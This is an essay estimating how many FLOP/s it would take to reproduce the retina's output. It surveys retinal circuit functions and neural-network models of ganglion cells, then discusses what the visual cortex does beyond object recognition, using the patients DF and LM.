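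The retina also adapts to contrast, the range between the dark and bright parts of a scene. Within about a tenth of a second of a rise in contrast, ganglion cells become slightly less sensitive and respond faster. Their sensitivity then keeps falling for many seconds. Gollisch and Meister think this slow fall comes largely from the bipolar cells' output terminals. Strong stimulation uses up the transmitter stored there, and the synapse takes 5 to 10 seconds to recover. In support, they note that photoreceptors show no such change and that blocking the amacrine cells' signals doesn't stop the adaptation.

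If each terminal is depleted separately, the same mechanism explains why ganglion cells adapt to patterns. After prolonged exposure to horizontal bars, the terminals that respond to them are depleted, so the cell responds less to horizontal patterns and more to vertical ones. A program could imitate this by storing one number for each of the 10 to 100 terminals a ganglion cell typically has.

Researchers have observed contrast adaptation in salamanders and primates as well as mice. In *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2016) found that they could describe the signal coming into one type of mouse ganglion cell as excitation divided by a slightly delayed suppression. This adds a second filter and a division, which also take little computation.

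### Detecting particular kinds of motion

In the 1960s, experimenters found ganglion cells in rabbits that fire strongly when a spot or bar moves in one direction and not at all when it moves in the opposite direction. Movement across a tenth of the receptive field is enough to produce this difference. The selectivity comes largely from starburst amacrine cells, which strongly inhibit the ganglion cell when something moves in the direction that doesn't make it fire. A program can get a similar result by multiplying the signal at each point by a delayed copy of the signal from the point to its left. An object moving right reaches the left point first, so the delayed copy arrives just as the object reaches the second point, and the product is large. Doing the same with the point to the right and subtracting one product from the other gives the direction. This takes a few operations per pair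 of points.

Mice have many direction-selective cells, but there is less evidence for such cells in primates. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* identifies a candidate type in macaques and leaves open whether other primate types remain undiscovered or the species really differ.

Another type of ganglion cell fires vigorously when an object in its centre moves differently from the background, and stays silent when the whole image moves together. This is useful because the eyes move even when someone tries to stare at a fixed point, so the whole image is always drifting on the retina. The cell gets excitation from the centre through the same threshold circuit as a Y cell. Amacrine cells with long fibres run a similar circuit over the wide area around the centre and send inhibition to it. Excitation and inhibition arrive together and cancel when the centre and background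 move at the same moments, but some excitation gets through when they move at different moments. Neither signal depends on the direction of motion or on the pattern, so the circuit works for any object on any background. Meister and a colleague had unpublished evidence of such a cell in mice, with strong connections to a part of the brain that directs the gaze.

One type of cell in the mouse retina detects approach. It fires when a dark spot expands, as the image of an approaching animal would, but does not fire when the spot moves sideways. OFF bipolar cells, which respond to dimming, excite it, and ON bipolar cells, which respond to brightening, inhibit it through amacrine cells. When a dark object moves sideways, its front edge might dim ten points while its back edge lets ten others brighten, so the net input to the cell is 10 − 10 = 0. When the object approaches, all its edges move outward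 and might dim 20 points and brighten none, for a net input of 20.

The amacrine cells in this circuit also carry signals from the rods in dim light, so a model that already includes them for night vision needs little more than some extra connections to detect approaching objects.

### Anticipation and eye movements

When an object moves, the most active ganglion cells in the retina are at the object's true position or along its front edge. The activity keeps up with the image although photoreceptors take several tens of milliseconds to respond fully, even in daylight. A well-served tennis ball travels about two metres in that time.

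Mechanisms already described can explain this anticipation. A ganglion cell's receptive field extends around its centre, so an approaching object excites the cell before reaching that centre. The fast form of contrast adaptation then shuts the response down while the object is still passing over, which shifts the activity towards the object's front. In salamanders the correction works well for objects with the size and speed of the insects they eat, but fails when an object is too faint or too fast. When an object turns sharply, the activity continues straight on for a few tens of milliseconds before catching up. In mice, according to a study that Carlsmith cites, a network of electrically coupled cells also registers the front edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever its speed. A model with contrast adaptation produces at least the first kind of anticipation without any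 added mechanism.

When one flash is missing from a regular series, some ganglion cells fire at about the moment it should have come, but how the retina does this is less clear. Gollisch and Meister described two competing explanations, one with an internal oscillator that locks on to the rhythm and one that needed only the combined signals of ON and OFF bipolar cells. Experiments at the time suggested that amacrine cells were unnecessary. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) reports that a neural network trained on retinal recordings reproduced the effect, and that its parts suggested an explanation based on bipolar cells with different timing. It also reports later experiments showing that the correct timing depends on an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with repeated use. The network therefore produced the right output through the wrong mechanism,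 which made it only weakly equivalent to the retina. Either mechanism seems to need only a few extra variables per cell.

Several times a second, the eyes jump to a new target and the image sweeps across the retina. Many types of ganglion cell respond very little during the sweep. Gollisch and Meister attribute this to amacrine cells that respond to motion of the whole image, perhaps in the same circuit that separates objects from their background. In *Suppression without inhibition*, Idrees, Baumann and colleagues (2022) have since proposed that a mechanism other than inhibition also contributes to the weak response.

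When the eyes come to rest on a new image, the timing of the retina's spikes carries information about it. In salamanders, one type of ganglion cell fires a burst of spikes after almost any new image, but the burst comes earlier if the cell's patch of the image has turned dark and later if it has turned bright. The brain could read a rough version of the image from the order of the first spikes. Ten detections a second, Moravec's figure, is too coarse to capture that order, so a machine that must reproduce it needs more updates per second, even if each update is no more complicated.

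Salamanders also have cells that normally signal dimming but switch to signaling brightening for a few hundred milliseconds after the image at the edge of the visual field shifts. Nobody has established what the switch is for.

### The number of ganglion cell types

The cells of each type cover the whole visual field, so each type sends the brain its own processed version of the image. In 2010, Gollisch and Meister put the number of types at about 15 in mammals generally and about 17 in primates. Virgili and Marre now give at least 32 in mice and 23 to 32 in macaques.

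The macaque range comes from *Functional diversity in the output of the primate retina* (2024), for which Kling, Cooler and colleagues recorded from isolated retinas with large electrode arrays. Besides the five well-known types, they distinguished 18 to 27 others by how the cells responded. Many had irregular receptive fields that did not fit the centre-surround pattern, and recordings from human retinas gave similar results. *Visual properties of human retinal ganglion cells* had already reported great variety in the responses of 324 human cells.

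These counts depend on the method. For mice, *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* lists estimates of about 12 types from cell shape, at least 16 from genetic markers and at least 30 from imaging of the cells' activity. *Transience of the Retinal Output*, a more recent review, gives about 46.

A new cell type may not have a new function, since it could apply the same filter as a known type at a different scale. But researchers have probably missed some functions, because most primate experiments covered only two classes of cell and the usual test stimulus was white noise, a random flicker. Under white noise, the cells that separate objects from their background look like ordinary centre-surround cells, because the flicker never contains an object moving against a background. In *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, Kling,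 Brackbill and colleagues (2025) used white noise to identify 936 macaque cells of 12 types, then recorded their responses to thousands of natural images, which separated certain types more clearly.

Discovering more cell types does not increase the number of cells. The optic nerve still has about a million fibres, and Moravec's calculation already allows 1,000 operations a second for each one. A newly discovered function raises the total only if the cells that perform it need more than that. If a fifth of the cells belong to poorly understood types and each of those needs 100 times Moravec's allowance, the total is about 21 times his figure.

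### What the omitted functions cost

Gollisch and Meister model retinal circuits with a few simple elements, such as filters, thresholds, weighted sums and inhibition, and report that these models predict real firing remarkably well. We can use these models to make a rough estimate of the retina's computation. If each ganglion cell has 100 bipolar inputs, the top of the usual range, and each input takes 50 FLOP per update, then each ganglion cell needs 5,000 FLOP per update. The 50 FLOP is a guess at what it takes to filter the light over space and time, apply inhibition and the threshold, track transmitter and add the result to the total. At ten updates a second, a million cells need 5e10 FLOP/s, 50 times Moravec's figure. At 100 updates a second, to follow the timing of spikes more closely, they need 5e11 FLOP/s.

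This calculation probably overestimates the compute needed for the bipolar cells, because it gives each ganglion cell its own, when neighbouring ganglion cells actually share them. Meister suggested a different upper limit, in which a model would need a "point neuron" (a simple unit that ignores the neuron's shape) for every cell in the retina. At 100 FLOP per update and 100 updates a second, 100 million such units need 1e12 FLOP/s. He thought a model could probably use less, because whole populations of cells behave regularly enough to simulate together.

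On these assumptions, the known functions raise the computation needed for the retina's job to between 50 and 1,000 times Moravec's figure, so f for his criterion is between 0.02 and 0.001. Carlsmith's retina-based estimates still differ by a factor of about 100,000 after allowing for the choice of scaling factor, and the omitted functions plausibly account for two or three of those five powers of ten. Carlsmith gives the high estimates very little weight, even less than the estimates from the visual cortex, which he already considers weak evidence.

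If undiscovered functions in the poorly understood fifth of the ganglion cells accounted for all five, each of those cells would need about 5e8 FLOP/s, half of what Moravec allowed for the entire retina. No function in the catalogue needs close to that much. The functions are variations on a few circuits, and several add almost no computation once a model includes the others.

### The difficulty of natural scenes

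A higher figure may be justified. Experimenters discovered most of these functions one at a time, using spots, bars and gratings designed to trigger them. In ordinary vision they all operate together, and models that work well on simple stimuli often fail on natural ones.

The standard simple model takes one weighted sum of the image and applies a threshold. Virgili and Marre report that it fails to predict responses to natural scenes in primates and other animals. Predicting responses to flashed photographs often takes two layers of sums and thresholds, and predicting responses to films seems to take at least three. The simple model also falls short for the most common primate cells. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* found small threshold units feeding into OFF midget cells, which serve fine detail, and a model with these units predicted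 the cells' responses better than a linear one. Gollisch and Meister make an exception for the centre of the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, where signals from different photoreceptors hardly converge and most of the circuits they describe cannot operate.

The retina itself has at least three stages, and a model with a unit for every cell already includes them, so needing three layers doesn't by itself imply much more computation. It would take much more if each stage needed hundreds of different filters at every point in the image, as in some networks fitted to retinal data. Virgili and Marre note that other kinds of model sometimes predict as well as deep networks, which suggests that these networks are at least somewhat larger than necessary.

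Changing conditions are another difficulty. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* describes evidence that whether a cell prefers brightening or dimming can depend on the background light. A model fitted in one set of conditions may therefore fail in another, and a test on a single film in steady light would not reveal the failure. Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024) built adaptation into their model in *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks*. This approach may need fewer resources than making a general-purpose network large enough to learn adaptation.

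Neuroscientists may also have misjudged the retina's overall purpose. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, the retina compresses the image by removing redundancy, such as the similarity between neighbouring points. The hypothesis explains centre-surround filtering well, because subtracting the surround removes much of what neighbouring points have in common. But *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (2024) links the retina's threshold circuits to signals that remain redundant. A program that only compressed images efficiently would therefore not reproduce the retina's output.

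Meister told Carlsmith that current models explain about 80% of the variance in the retina's responses to natural scenes. If that is a share of the total variance, some of the missing 20% is noise that no model could predict. Explaining the rest could take a disproportionate amount of computation. If every halving of the error took ten times as much computation, for instance, reducing it from 20% to 5% would take 100 times as much. Nobody has shown that the requirement rises this steeply, but the accuracy of today's models does not rule it out.

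How much the rest of the retina's output matters depends on how the brain uses it. People with artificial retinas are still functionally blind after 30 years of work on the devices, but Meister attributes this to the connection between the device and the nerve fibres, not to the computation. The electrodes stimulate many fibres at once, and engineers don't know beforehand which types of cell they will reach. He said researchers in the field generally agree that if they could connect to each fibre separately, they could compute signals that would let the brain see. Restoring sight is a looser criterion than reproducing the original signals, and a machine might meet it with far less than the retina's full output.

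## Networks trained to predict recorded retinal responses

Researchers can test directly whether a model reproduces the retina's signals by measuring how well it predicts the recorded responses of ganglion cells in isolated retinas. Carlsmith's high estimates for the retina's task, 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s, come from two neural networks fitted to such recordings. Both estimates are at least 10,000 times Moravec's.

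### Linear-nonlinear and generalised linear models

Researchers call the standard simple model from the previous section, one weighted sum followed by a threshold, the linear-nonlinear (LN) model. Virgili and Marre describe it with a formula that amounts to:

r = φ(K · x)

Here x lists the brightness of every pixel near the cell over the last few hundred milliseconds. K holds one weight for each of those values, and K · x is the weighted sum. The function φ turns the sum into a firing rate, which cannot be negative. To find K, experimenters usually show the retina white noise and average the images that came just before the cell's spikes. The average often has the centre-surround shape.

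An LN model needs little computation. For a patch of 15 by 15 pixels and 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds, K has 9,000 weights. At two FLOP per weight, one prediction takes 18,000 FLOP, and a hundred predictions a second take 1.8e6 FLOP/s. K often splits into a spatial filter and a temporal filter. A program can then apply the spatial filter once to each new frame (about 450 FLOP) and the temporal filter to the last 40 results (about 80 FLOP). This reduces the requirement to 5.3e4 FLOP/s per cell, or 5.3e10 FLOP/s for a million cells.

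The LN model fails to predict the response to the moving grating from the previous section because it sums its inputs before applying a threshold. The filter K also changes with the stimulus because the retina adapts, so a filter measured with white noise may be wrong for a film.

A generalised linear model (GLM) adds a second weighted sum, over the cell's own recent spikes:

r = φ(K · x + h · y)

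The list y records when the cell recently fired, and h holds the weights. Negative weights for the last few milliseconds make the cell less likely to fire again immediately, as in real neurons. Some versions also include the recent spikes of neighbouring cells. The output is the cell's chance of firing in a short time step. With 100 past steps, the extra sum takes 200 FLOP per prediction. But a GLM adds up the image before applying any threshold, so it also misses the moving grating.

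### A three-layer convolutional network

Stephen Baccus's group at Stanford began publishing convolutional network models of the retina in 2016. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Carlsmith used a 2019 draft of the group's fuller study, *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave the network three layers because the retina has three layers of cell bodies.

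The network's input is a 40-frame film of 50 by 50 pixels, with one frame every 10 milliseconds. The first layer has eight filters, each covering 15 by 15 pixels and all 40 frames. Each filter fits into the image at 36 by 36 positions, so the layer has 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 units. Each unit replaces a negative result with zero. The second layer has eight filters of 11 by 11 positions that combine all eight sets of first-layer results, which leaves 26 by 26 positions. For each ganglion cell, the third layer takes a weighted sum of all second-layer results and turns it into a firing rate.

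The researchers trained the network on tiger salamander cells, using natural photographs jittered to imitate eye movements. They fitted all the cells from one retina together, typically 5 to 15. According to Carlsmith, the predictions correlated with the recorded responses at more than 0.7, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the retina. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), Baccus similarly put the network's correlation at 85–90% of the correlation between repeats.

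The retina's reliability is the correlation between two sets of its responses to the same film. The noise ceiling is higher than this because both sets contain noise, while a model's predictions do not. If the reliability is 0.8 and both comparisons use responses averaged over the same number of repeats, a perfect model would reach a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89. A network with a correlation of 0.7 then reaches 78% of the ceiling and explains 0.49/0.8, or 61%, of the explainable variance.

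This affects Baccus's proposed criterion for a match. He expected neuroscientists to agree that a model captures everything the retina sends to the brain if its correlation with each cell equals the correlation between repeats and it also reproduces the correlations between cells. On the assumption above, a model with a correlation of 0.8 would still miss a fifth of the explainable variance. Its predictions would resemble a recording as closely as a second recording does, but its errors would be the same on every repeat, unlike the retina's noise. Baccus noted that missing a tiger in the bushes might barely lower a model's correlation.

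How much the network improves on earlier models is disputed. The 2016 version appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where an expert reviewer found major problems with the study's design and said the study had not justified the claim that convolutional networks markedly outperform earlier models. Another summarised the same results as showing that the network predicts responses nearly as accurately as the cells' variability allows and overfits less than LN models.

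### A recurrent network for primate cells

Batty and colleagues (2017) modelled parasol cells, primate ganglion cells that have larger receptive fields and respond faster than midget cells, in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*. Their network has two layers of 50 units and receives one frame at a time, a patch of 31 by 31 pixels. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its input from the layer below and its own layer's activity at the previous step. That earlier activity carries information forward in time, so the network doesn't need a stack of earlier frames. Its output is the cell's predicted firing in steps of 0.83 milliseconds.

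After training on surprisingly little data, such networks predicted the responses of ON and OFF parasol cells to a new natural film better than LN models and GLMs did in both experiments. Carlsmith puts their score at about 80% of the explainable variance. This is hard to compare with the convolutional network's 61% because the two studies used different animals, cells, films and time steps.

### How many cells can share a network

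Open Philanthropy's notes include a calculation of the convolutional network's FLOP, which counts a multiplication and an addition separately:

| Layer | Units | FLOP per unit | FLOP per 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36 × 36 × 8 = 10,368 | 40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1 = 18,001 | 1.87e8 |
| Second | 26 × 26 × 8 = 5,408 | 8 × 11 × 11 × 2 + 1 = 1,937 | 1.05e7 |
| Third | 1 per ganglion cell | 8 × 26 × 26 × 2 = 10,816 | 1.08e4 |

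The total for one cell is 1.97e8 FLOP per 10 milliseconds, or about 2e10 FLOP/s. The first layer accounts for 95% of it. A second ganglion cell that uses the same first two layers adds only 10,816 FLOP per step, or 1.1e6 FLOP/s. If N cells share the network, each one therefore needs:

FLOP/s per cell = 1.97e10 / N + 1.1e6

| Cells sharing the network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a million cells |
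|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2e10 | 2e16 |
| 10 | 2e9 | 2e15 |
| 676 | 3e7 | 3e13 |
| 2,500 | 9e6 | 9e12 |

A typical experiment records about ten cells. Baccus could easily imagine 676, one for each position in the second layer, or 2,500, one for each pixel of the input. Carlsmith used 2,500, rounded the result to 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, and got 1e13 FLOP/s for the retina. He said he had no clear sense of how to choose the number. Using 2,500 cells instead of ten lowers the estimate by a factor of more than 200 without changing the network's design or score.

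Running the first two layers once over the whole image, instead of dividing it into patches, would make the choice less arbitrary. Each ganglion cell would then take its weighted sum from the area around it. Each pixel would need eight first-layer units and eight second-layer units, or about 1.6e7 FLOP/s. An image of a million pixels would need 1.6e13 FLOP/s, and the million output sums would add 1e12. With one pixel for each of the 5 million cones, the photoreceptors that work in bright light, the total is about 8e13. With one for each of 100 million photoreceptors, it is 1.6e15, and the filters would also have to span more pixels to cover the same area. Carlsmith's 1e13 therefore corresponds roughly to an image with one pixel per ganglion cell.

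Sharing also assumes that eight filters per layer are enough for every cell in the patch. The researchers fitted these filters to a few salamander cells, while a primate patch would contain 20 or more cell types. Doubling the filters in each layer would double the first layer's FLOP and quadruple the second layer's. However, Baccus expected similar success with arbitrary sets of cells, because his group had not selected the ones it recorded.

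The recurrent network's first layer has 50 units with 961 + 50 inputs each, and its second has 50 units with 50 + 50 inputs each. This comes to about 55,000 multiplications and as many additions, or 1.1e5 FLOP per step. At 1,200 steps a second, the network needs 1.3e8 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounded to 1e8. He was unsure how to scale this to the retina, so he counted one whole network per cell and got 1e14 FLOP/s.

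Carlsmith's two estimates thus rest on opposite assumptions about whether cells can share a network. If each network served only one cell, the convolutional network would need about 150 times as many FLOP/s as the recurrent one, yet his retina estimate based on it is a tenth as large. If ten parasol cells could share a recurrent network, the recurrent estimate would also fall to about 1e13 FLOP/s. Sharing would work only if one patch covered all ten receptive fields. If each cell needed a patch centred on itself, the program would have to run the network once per cell, even with the same weights.

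A recurrent network of the same size would need a twelfth of the FLOP/s if it used time steps of 10 milliseconds. Whether it would be good enough depends on how precisely the brain reads spike timing.

### New stimuli and correlations between cells

A model that scores highly on one kind of film may not do well on others. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) report in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* that the convolutional network, trained only on natural scenes, also reproduced the retina's responses to eight classes of artificial stimulus. These included moving bars, whose position the retina anticipates, and bars that suddenly reverse direction, which make cells near the turning point fire strongly. Networks trained on white noise did not generalise this way.

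The evidence from primates is less encouraging. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation*, studied whether ganglion cells process natural scenes differently from white noise. Virgili and Marre cite the work as evidence that deep networks can transfer poorly to new stimuli even when trained with measures against overfitting. Part of the failure may come from the retina itself, because if ganglion cells adapt to the statistics of natural scenes, a model with fixed filters can predict responses to both kinds of stimulus accurately only if it has learned to distinguish them.

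Baccus's group had not really tested dim light or rapid changes between bright and dim light. Baccus thought adaptation would be easy to add, because photoreceptors respond almost linearly at a given average light level and his group already had a simplified model that captured adaptation in many settings.

E.J. Chichilnisky, a Stanford neuroscientist who is developing an artificial retina, was more cautious. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), he said that researchers were not that close to reproducing every spike in every condition, although they might be able to see the end of the road. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from some 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even this might not be enough. Showing a retina every possible stimulus would take lifetimes. Retinas also differ between species, and perhaps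 between people, so a model that fits one animal may need new data for another. Nobody can yet say what size of model is adequate, though none of this shows that an adequate model would need more FLOP/s.

Another gap is in how cells fire together. Neighbouring ganglion cells receive signals from some of the same cells, so noise in those shared inputs can make two neighbours fire extra spikes on the same repeat of a film. A model that correctly predicts each cell's average response but adds independent noise to each will miss these shared spikes. Baccus said that most researchers think such correlations matter, and that his group had not yet checked whether its network reproduced them. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes*, a 2024 study, uses a later network that captures these correlations during natural scenes.

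Adding correlations might take very little computation. If a program added random noise to every unit in the first two layers of the convolutional network, the noise would spread to all the cells that use those units. At ten FLOP per random number, generating the noise would take about 160,000 FLOP per step, less than 0.1% of the total.

### The missing-flash dispute

Tanaka and colleagues wanted to know how the convolutional network reproduced the burst of spikes at a missing flash. They started from a blank stimulus, raised the contrast to its full value in small steps, and added up how much of the change in the response came through each first-layer unit. These contributions sum exactly to the network's response. For a flash that fills the screen, every unit with the same filter receives the same input, so the team could combine the 10,368 contributions into eight totals, one per filter.

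Three filters mattered most, and the researchers interpreted them as three kinds of bipolar cell. One responded to dimming and two to brightening. One of the brightening filters peaked early but contributed only when the flashes were rapid, while the other peaked later and contributed at every rate. Together, they moved the peak of the burst earlier when the flashes came faster. In real retinas, the delay is proportional to the interval between flashes at 6 to 12 flashes a second.

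This explanation appeared to improve on both earlier ones. An older model with one ON and one OFF pathway shifted the start of the burst but not its peak. The other, that bipolar cells oscillate in time with the flashes, conflicted with direct recordings that found no such change in their rhythm. The new explanation also required ON bipolar cells, consistent with earlier drug experiments suggesting that the effect depends on them.

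Ebert and colleagues (2024), whose work Virgili and Marre describe, then traced the timing to the amacrine cell with weakening synapses. Bipolar cells still carry the signals, but this finding contradicts the claim that differences in their timing are the key. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, a mouse study from 2024, still lists the network analysis among explanations of the effect.

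The dispute matters for estimates of computing power because the network has no synapses that weaken. Its only record of the past is 400 milliseconds of film, enough for two to five flashes at these rates, so it can reproduce the effect only by combining large fixed filters. A program with weakening synapses could store one number per synapse and update it with a few operations. The network's FLOP/s are therefore poor evidence of how much computation the retina's own method would take.

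Chichilnisky made a similar point with an analogy. A polynomial with many terms can approximate a cosine, but using the cosine itself is much simpler. Baccus also expected that his networks could be simpler if they included some of the retina's nonlinear mechanisms, though he would not include every biological detail.

### Whether the retina needs networks this large

Carlsmith suspected that the two networks waste computation, partly because their FLOP/s depend on choices, such as the input size and the architecture, that nobody had shown to be necessary. He also compared the convolutional network with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten colour images a second, each with 20 times as many pixels as the retinal network's input. The retinal network needs about 40 times as many FLOP per pixel per second, because it updates ten times as often and uses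 about four times as many FLOP per pixel in each update.

The first layer is the clearest place to save computation. It applies 9,000 weights per unit every 10 milliseconds, although 39 of the 40 frames were already in the previous step's input. If each filter split into a spatial part and a temporal part, as in the less compute-intensive LN model, a first-layer unit would need about 530 FLOP per step instead of 18,000. The network's first two layers would then need about 1.6e9 FLOP/s, and with 2,500 cells sharing the network, the retina would need about 1.7e12 FLOP/s. Some filters, including those that respond to one direction of motion, don't split this way, but a program could approximate many of them with the sum of two or three filters that do.

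Extra layers would matter less, since two more like the second would add about a tenth to the total. Baccus thought that five layers might be necessary instead of three, because ganglion and amacrine cells do some processing in their branches, but his group had not seen any improvement from adding layers.

Newer work on primates shows how far a much simpler model can go. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, recorded from marmosets, a small monkey, and added a single term to the LN model:

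r = φ(average brightness + w × local contrast)

The average is the LN model's weighted sum. Local contrast is the standard deviation of the time-filtered brightness within the receptive field, so it is high for a fine grating even when the average is zero. After measuring a cell's filters, the researchers had to fit only four numbers: the weight w and three that set the shape of φ.

On a natural film with simulated eye movements, the added term raised the average correlation with the recorded responses by 5% for OFF parasol cells, 6% for ON parasol cells and 32% for a mixed group of large OFF cells. It made no difference for OFF midget cells, perhaps because their receptive fields are too small to contain much texture in natural images. With white noise, it raised the correlation for every group, by 8% to 41%.

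The researchers also compared their model with a subunit model, which divides the receptive field into smaller filters, each with its own threshold. The subunit model is closer to the retina's anatomy, but it predicted responses to white noise less well in all four groups. Sridhar and colleagues attribute much of this to limited data, since the subunit model did relatively better for parasol cells with more recorded spikes. A score from a limited recording can therefore favour a model that is too simple, so the result doesn't show that the retina lacks subunits. A large network can also score highly while being bigger than necessary.

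With the same patch and time steps as the LN example, the contrast model needs about 2e6 FLOP/s per cell, or 2e12 for the retina. Most of this computation filters each pixel over time, and cells of the same type could share that filtering. *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues, 2018) fitted earlier subunit models, with thousands of weights, to 40 minutes of responses to white noise. The models predicted spikes 53% better than LN models, and their subunits resembled bipolar cells. With 5,000 weights and 100 updates a second, such a model needs a similar amount of computation to the contrast model, at 1e6 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e12 for the retina.

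Like Meister, Baccus described a model with roughly one simple unit per cell, though he thought one unit might be enough for every two or three cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells. If each of 100 million photoreceptors needs a 40-step filter and each of 11 million other cells has 100 inputs, all updated 100 times a second, the photoreceptors need 8e11 FLOP/s and the other cells 2e11. The total is 1e12 FLOP/s. Baccus thought a fairly small network of the kind his group uses would probably be enough, given unlimited data. Chichilnisky expected the best models to lie somewhere between LN models and detailed biophysical ones, so the total could be higher.

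The evidence favours about 1e12 FLOP/s over Carlsmith's 1e13 or 1e14, though not decisively. The comparisons with LN and subunit models do not show that the small models would match a deep network on natural films, and a 6% gain over an LN model could leave much of the explainable variance unexplained. Researchers could test this by training networks of decreasing size on the same primate recordings and finding the size at which the score begins to fall. The test would need to include new light levels and kinds of film, because the smallest network that predicts one recording may be too small to predict responses to other things the eye sees.

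## What the visual cortex does besides recognising objects

Unlike the retina, whose output leaves by a single route, the visual cortex sends signals between its own areas, to regions that plan movements and to regions that store memories. Estimators who start from the visual cortex usually compare it with an image classifier, so they need to know what else the region does before they can say what share of its job a classifier does.

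### Core object recognition

Of the visual cortex's functions, image classifiers come closest to core object recognition. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) defines this as the ability to quickly tell one object from all other possible objects, despite changes in its position, size, viewing angle and background. The viewer sees the image for less than 200 milliseconds, with no hint of what will appear or where. The object lies within about the central 10 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length.

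These limits match a single glance. The eyes usually rest on one spot for 200 to 500 milliseconds before moving, so the brain has to identify what is at the centre within that time. People can respond to an object in a new image in about 350 milliseconds and monkeys in about 250, including the time it takes to move. The definition includes what DiCarlo and colleagues consider the hard part of recognition, which is that the same car almost never casts the same image on the retina twice. It excludes anything that needs a second look. *Beyond core object recognition* also excludes partly hidden objects, because recognising them seems to depend on recurrent processing.

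DiCarlo and colleagues set aside object tracking, segmentation (working out which parts of an image belong together), obstacle avoidance and grasping. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* likewise treats core recognition as one important subproblem of primate vision. Yet DiCarlo and colleagues note that about half of the monkey's neocortex (the layered outer sheet of the brain) handles vision, and they take this as a sign of how much computation object recognition needs. That inference is weak because that half also performs the functions they set aside.

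Naming the objects in an ordinary scene requires choosing where to look as well as core recognition. Rolls and Webb (2014), in *Finding and recognizing objects in natural scenes*, built a model that handles these two steps separately. One part, which stands in for some of the dorsal pathway, selects conspicuous places, and a model of the ventral pathway then processes a patch about 9 degrees across at each one. The model recognised about 90% of objects correctly, though it had only four to choose from. Recordings give this division some support. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* reports that the receptive fields of IT neurons can be 70 degrees across when an object appears on a blank screen, but shrink to a radius of about 8 degrees in a complex scene.

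Looking at one patch at a time could save a lot of computation. A scene of 60 by 40 degrees contains 24 patches of 10 by 10 degrees. If the eyes visit only four of them, the recognition system does a sixth of the work of processing the whole scene. But choosing the four patches also takes computation, which a classifier's FLOP count doesn't include.

### A patient who can grasp shapes but not recognise them

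In 1988, carbon monoxide from a poorly vented water heater nearly killed a 34-year-old woman whom researchers call DF. When she came out of her coma, she could no longer recognise common objects, or even her husband, by sight. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, review two decades of tests on her. DF cannot tell a square block from a rectangular one with the same surface area. When she tries to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, she does no better than chance. But when she reaches to pick the block up, her hand opens in proportion to its width before she touches it. She also turns her wrist to roughly the right angle when she posts a card through a slot.

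In 1991, Goodale, Milner and colleagues described a patient who had trouble telling objects apart by sight but put her fingers in the right places when she picked them up. Her worst damage is on both sides of the brain, in a part of the ventral pathway that is important for recognising objects. A parietal area that helps to control grasping is still active when she picks things up. *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape* describes a patient with the opposite problem, who could easily tell objects apart by sight but put her fingers in the wrong places when she picked them up.

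It is less certain how cleanly the two functions separate. DF also has damage in her dorsal pathway, she misses targets off to one side when she reaches for them, and her grip matches an object's width slightly less well than other people's. Schenk (2012), in *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF*, argued that she needs touch to make up for her poor vision. He used a mirror so that DF saw a block where there was nothing to touch, and her grip no longer matched its width. Whitwell and colleagues reply that anyone whose fingers close on empty air is only pretending to grasp, and has to rely on how wide the block looks. They note that healthy people's hand movements in this task resemble the ones they make to show an object's width. On either account, when DF picks up a real block, visual information about its width must reach her hand before she touches it, even though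 she can't report the width.

Grasping also needs outputs that a classifier doesn't produce. A classifier should label a mug "mug" whatever its size or angle, whereas a hand needs the mug's width, its angle and places to put the finger and thumb. A network might have this information in its intermediate layers, but someone would still have to build the part that turns it into a movement.

DF's remaining vision also helps to separate the perception of shape from the perception of surface properties. She can still see colours and textures fairly well, so experimenters match the blocks in both to keep her from using them to tell the blocks apart. But in their case report, *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'*, Milner, Perrett and colleagues found that she had trouble judging how much light a surface reflects, although her colour vision was largely preserved.

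### Loss of motion vision

*The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* (Zihl and Heywood, 2015) describes a woman, known as LM, who lost the ability to see movement after a clot in the veins of her brain damaged both hemispheres in 1978. People and cars seemed to be in one place and then suddenly in another. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, so she couldn't tell when to stop. But her colour vision, perception of form and depth, and recognition of objects and faces were normal or nearly so.

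LM could still see slow movement but had great difficulty with anything faster than about 6 degrees a second. Someone five metres away walking across her path at a normal pace moves at about 16 degrees a second. Her damage probably included the human counterpart of MT (also called V5), an area in monkeys where most neurons respond to a particular direction of motion. Monkeys without MT have similar impairments.

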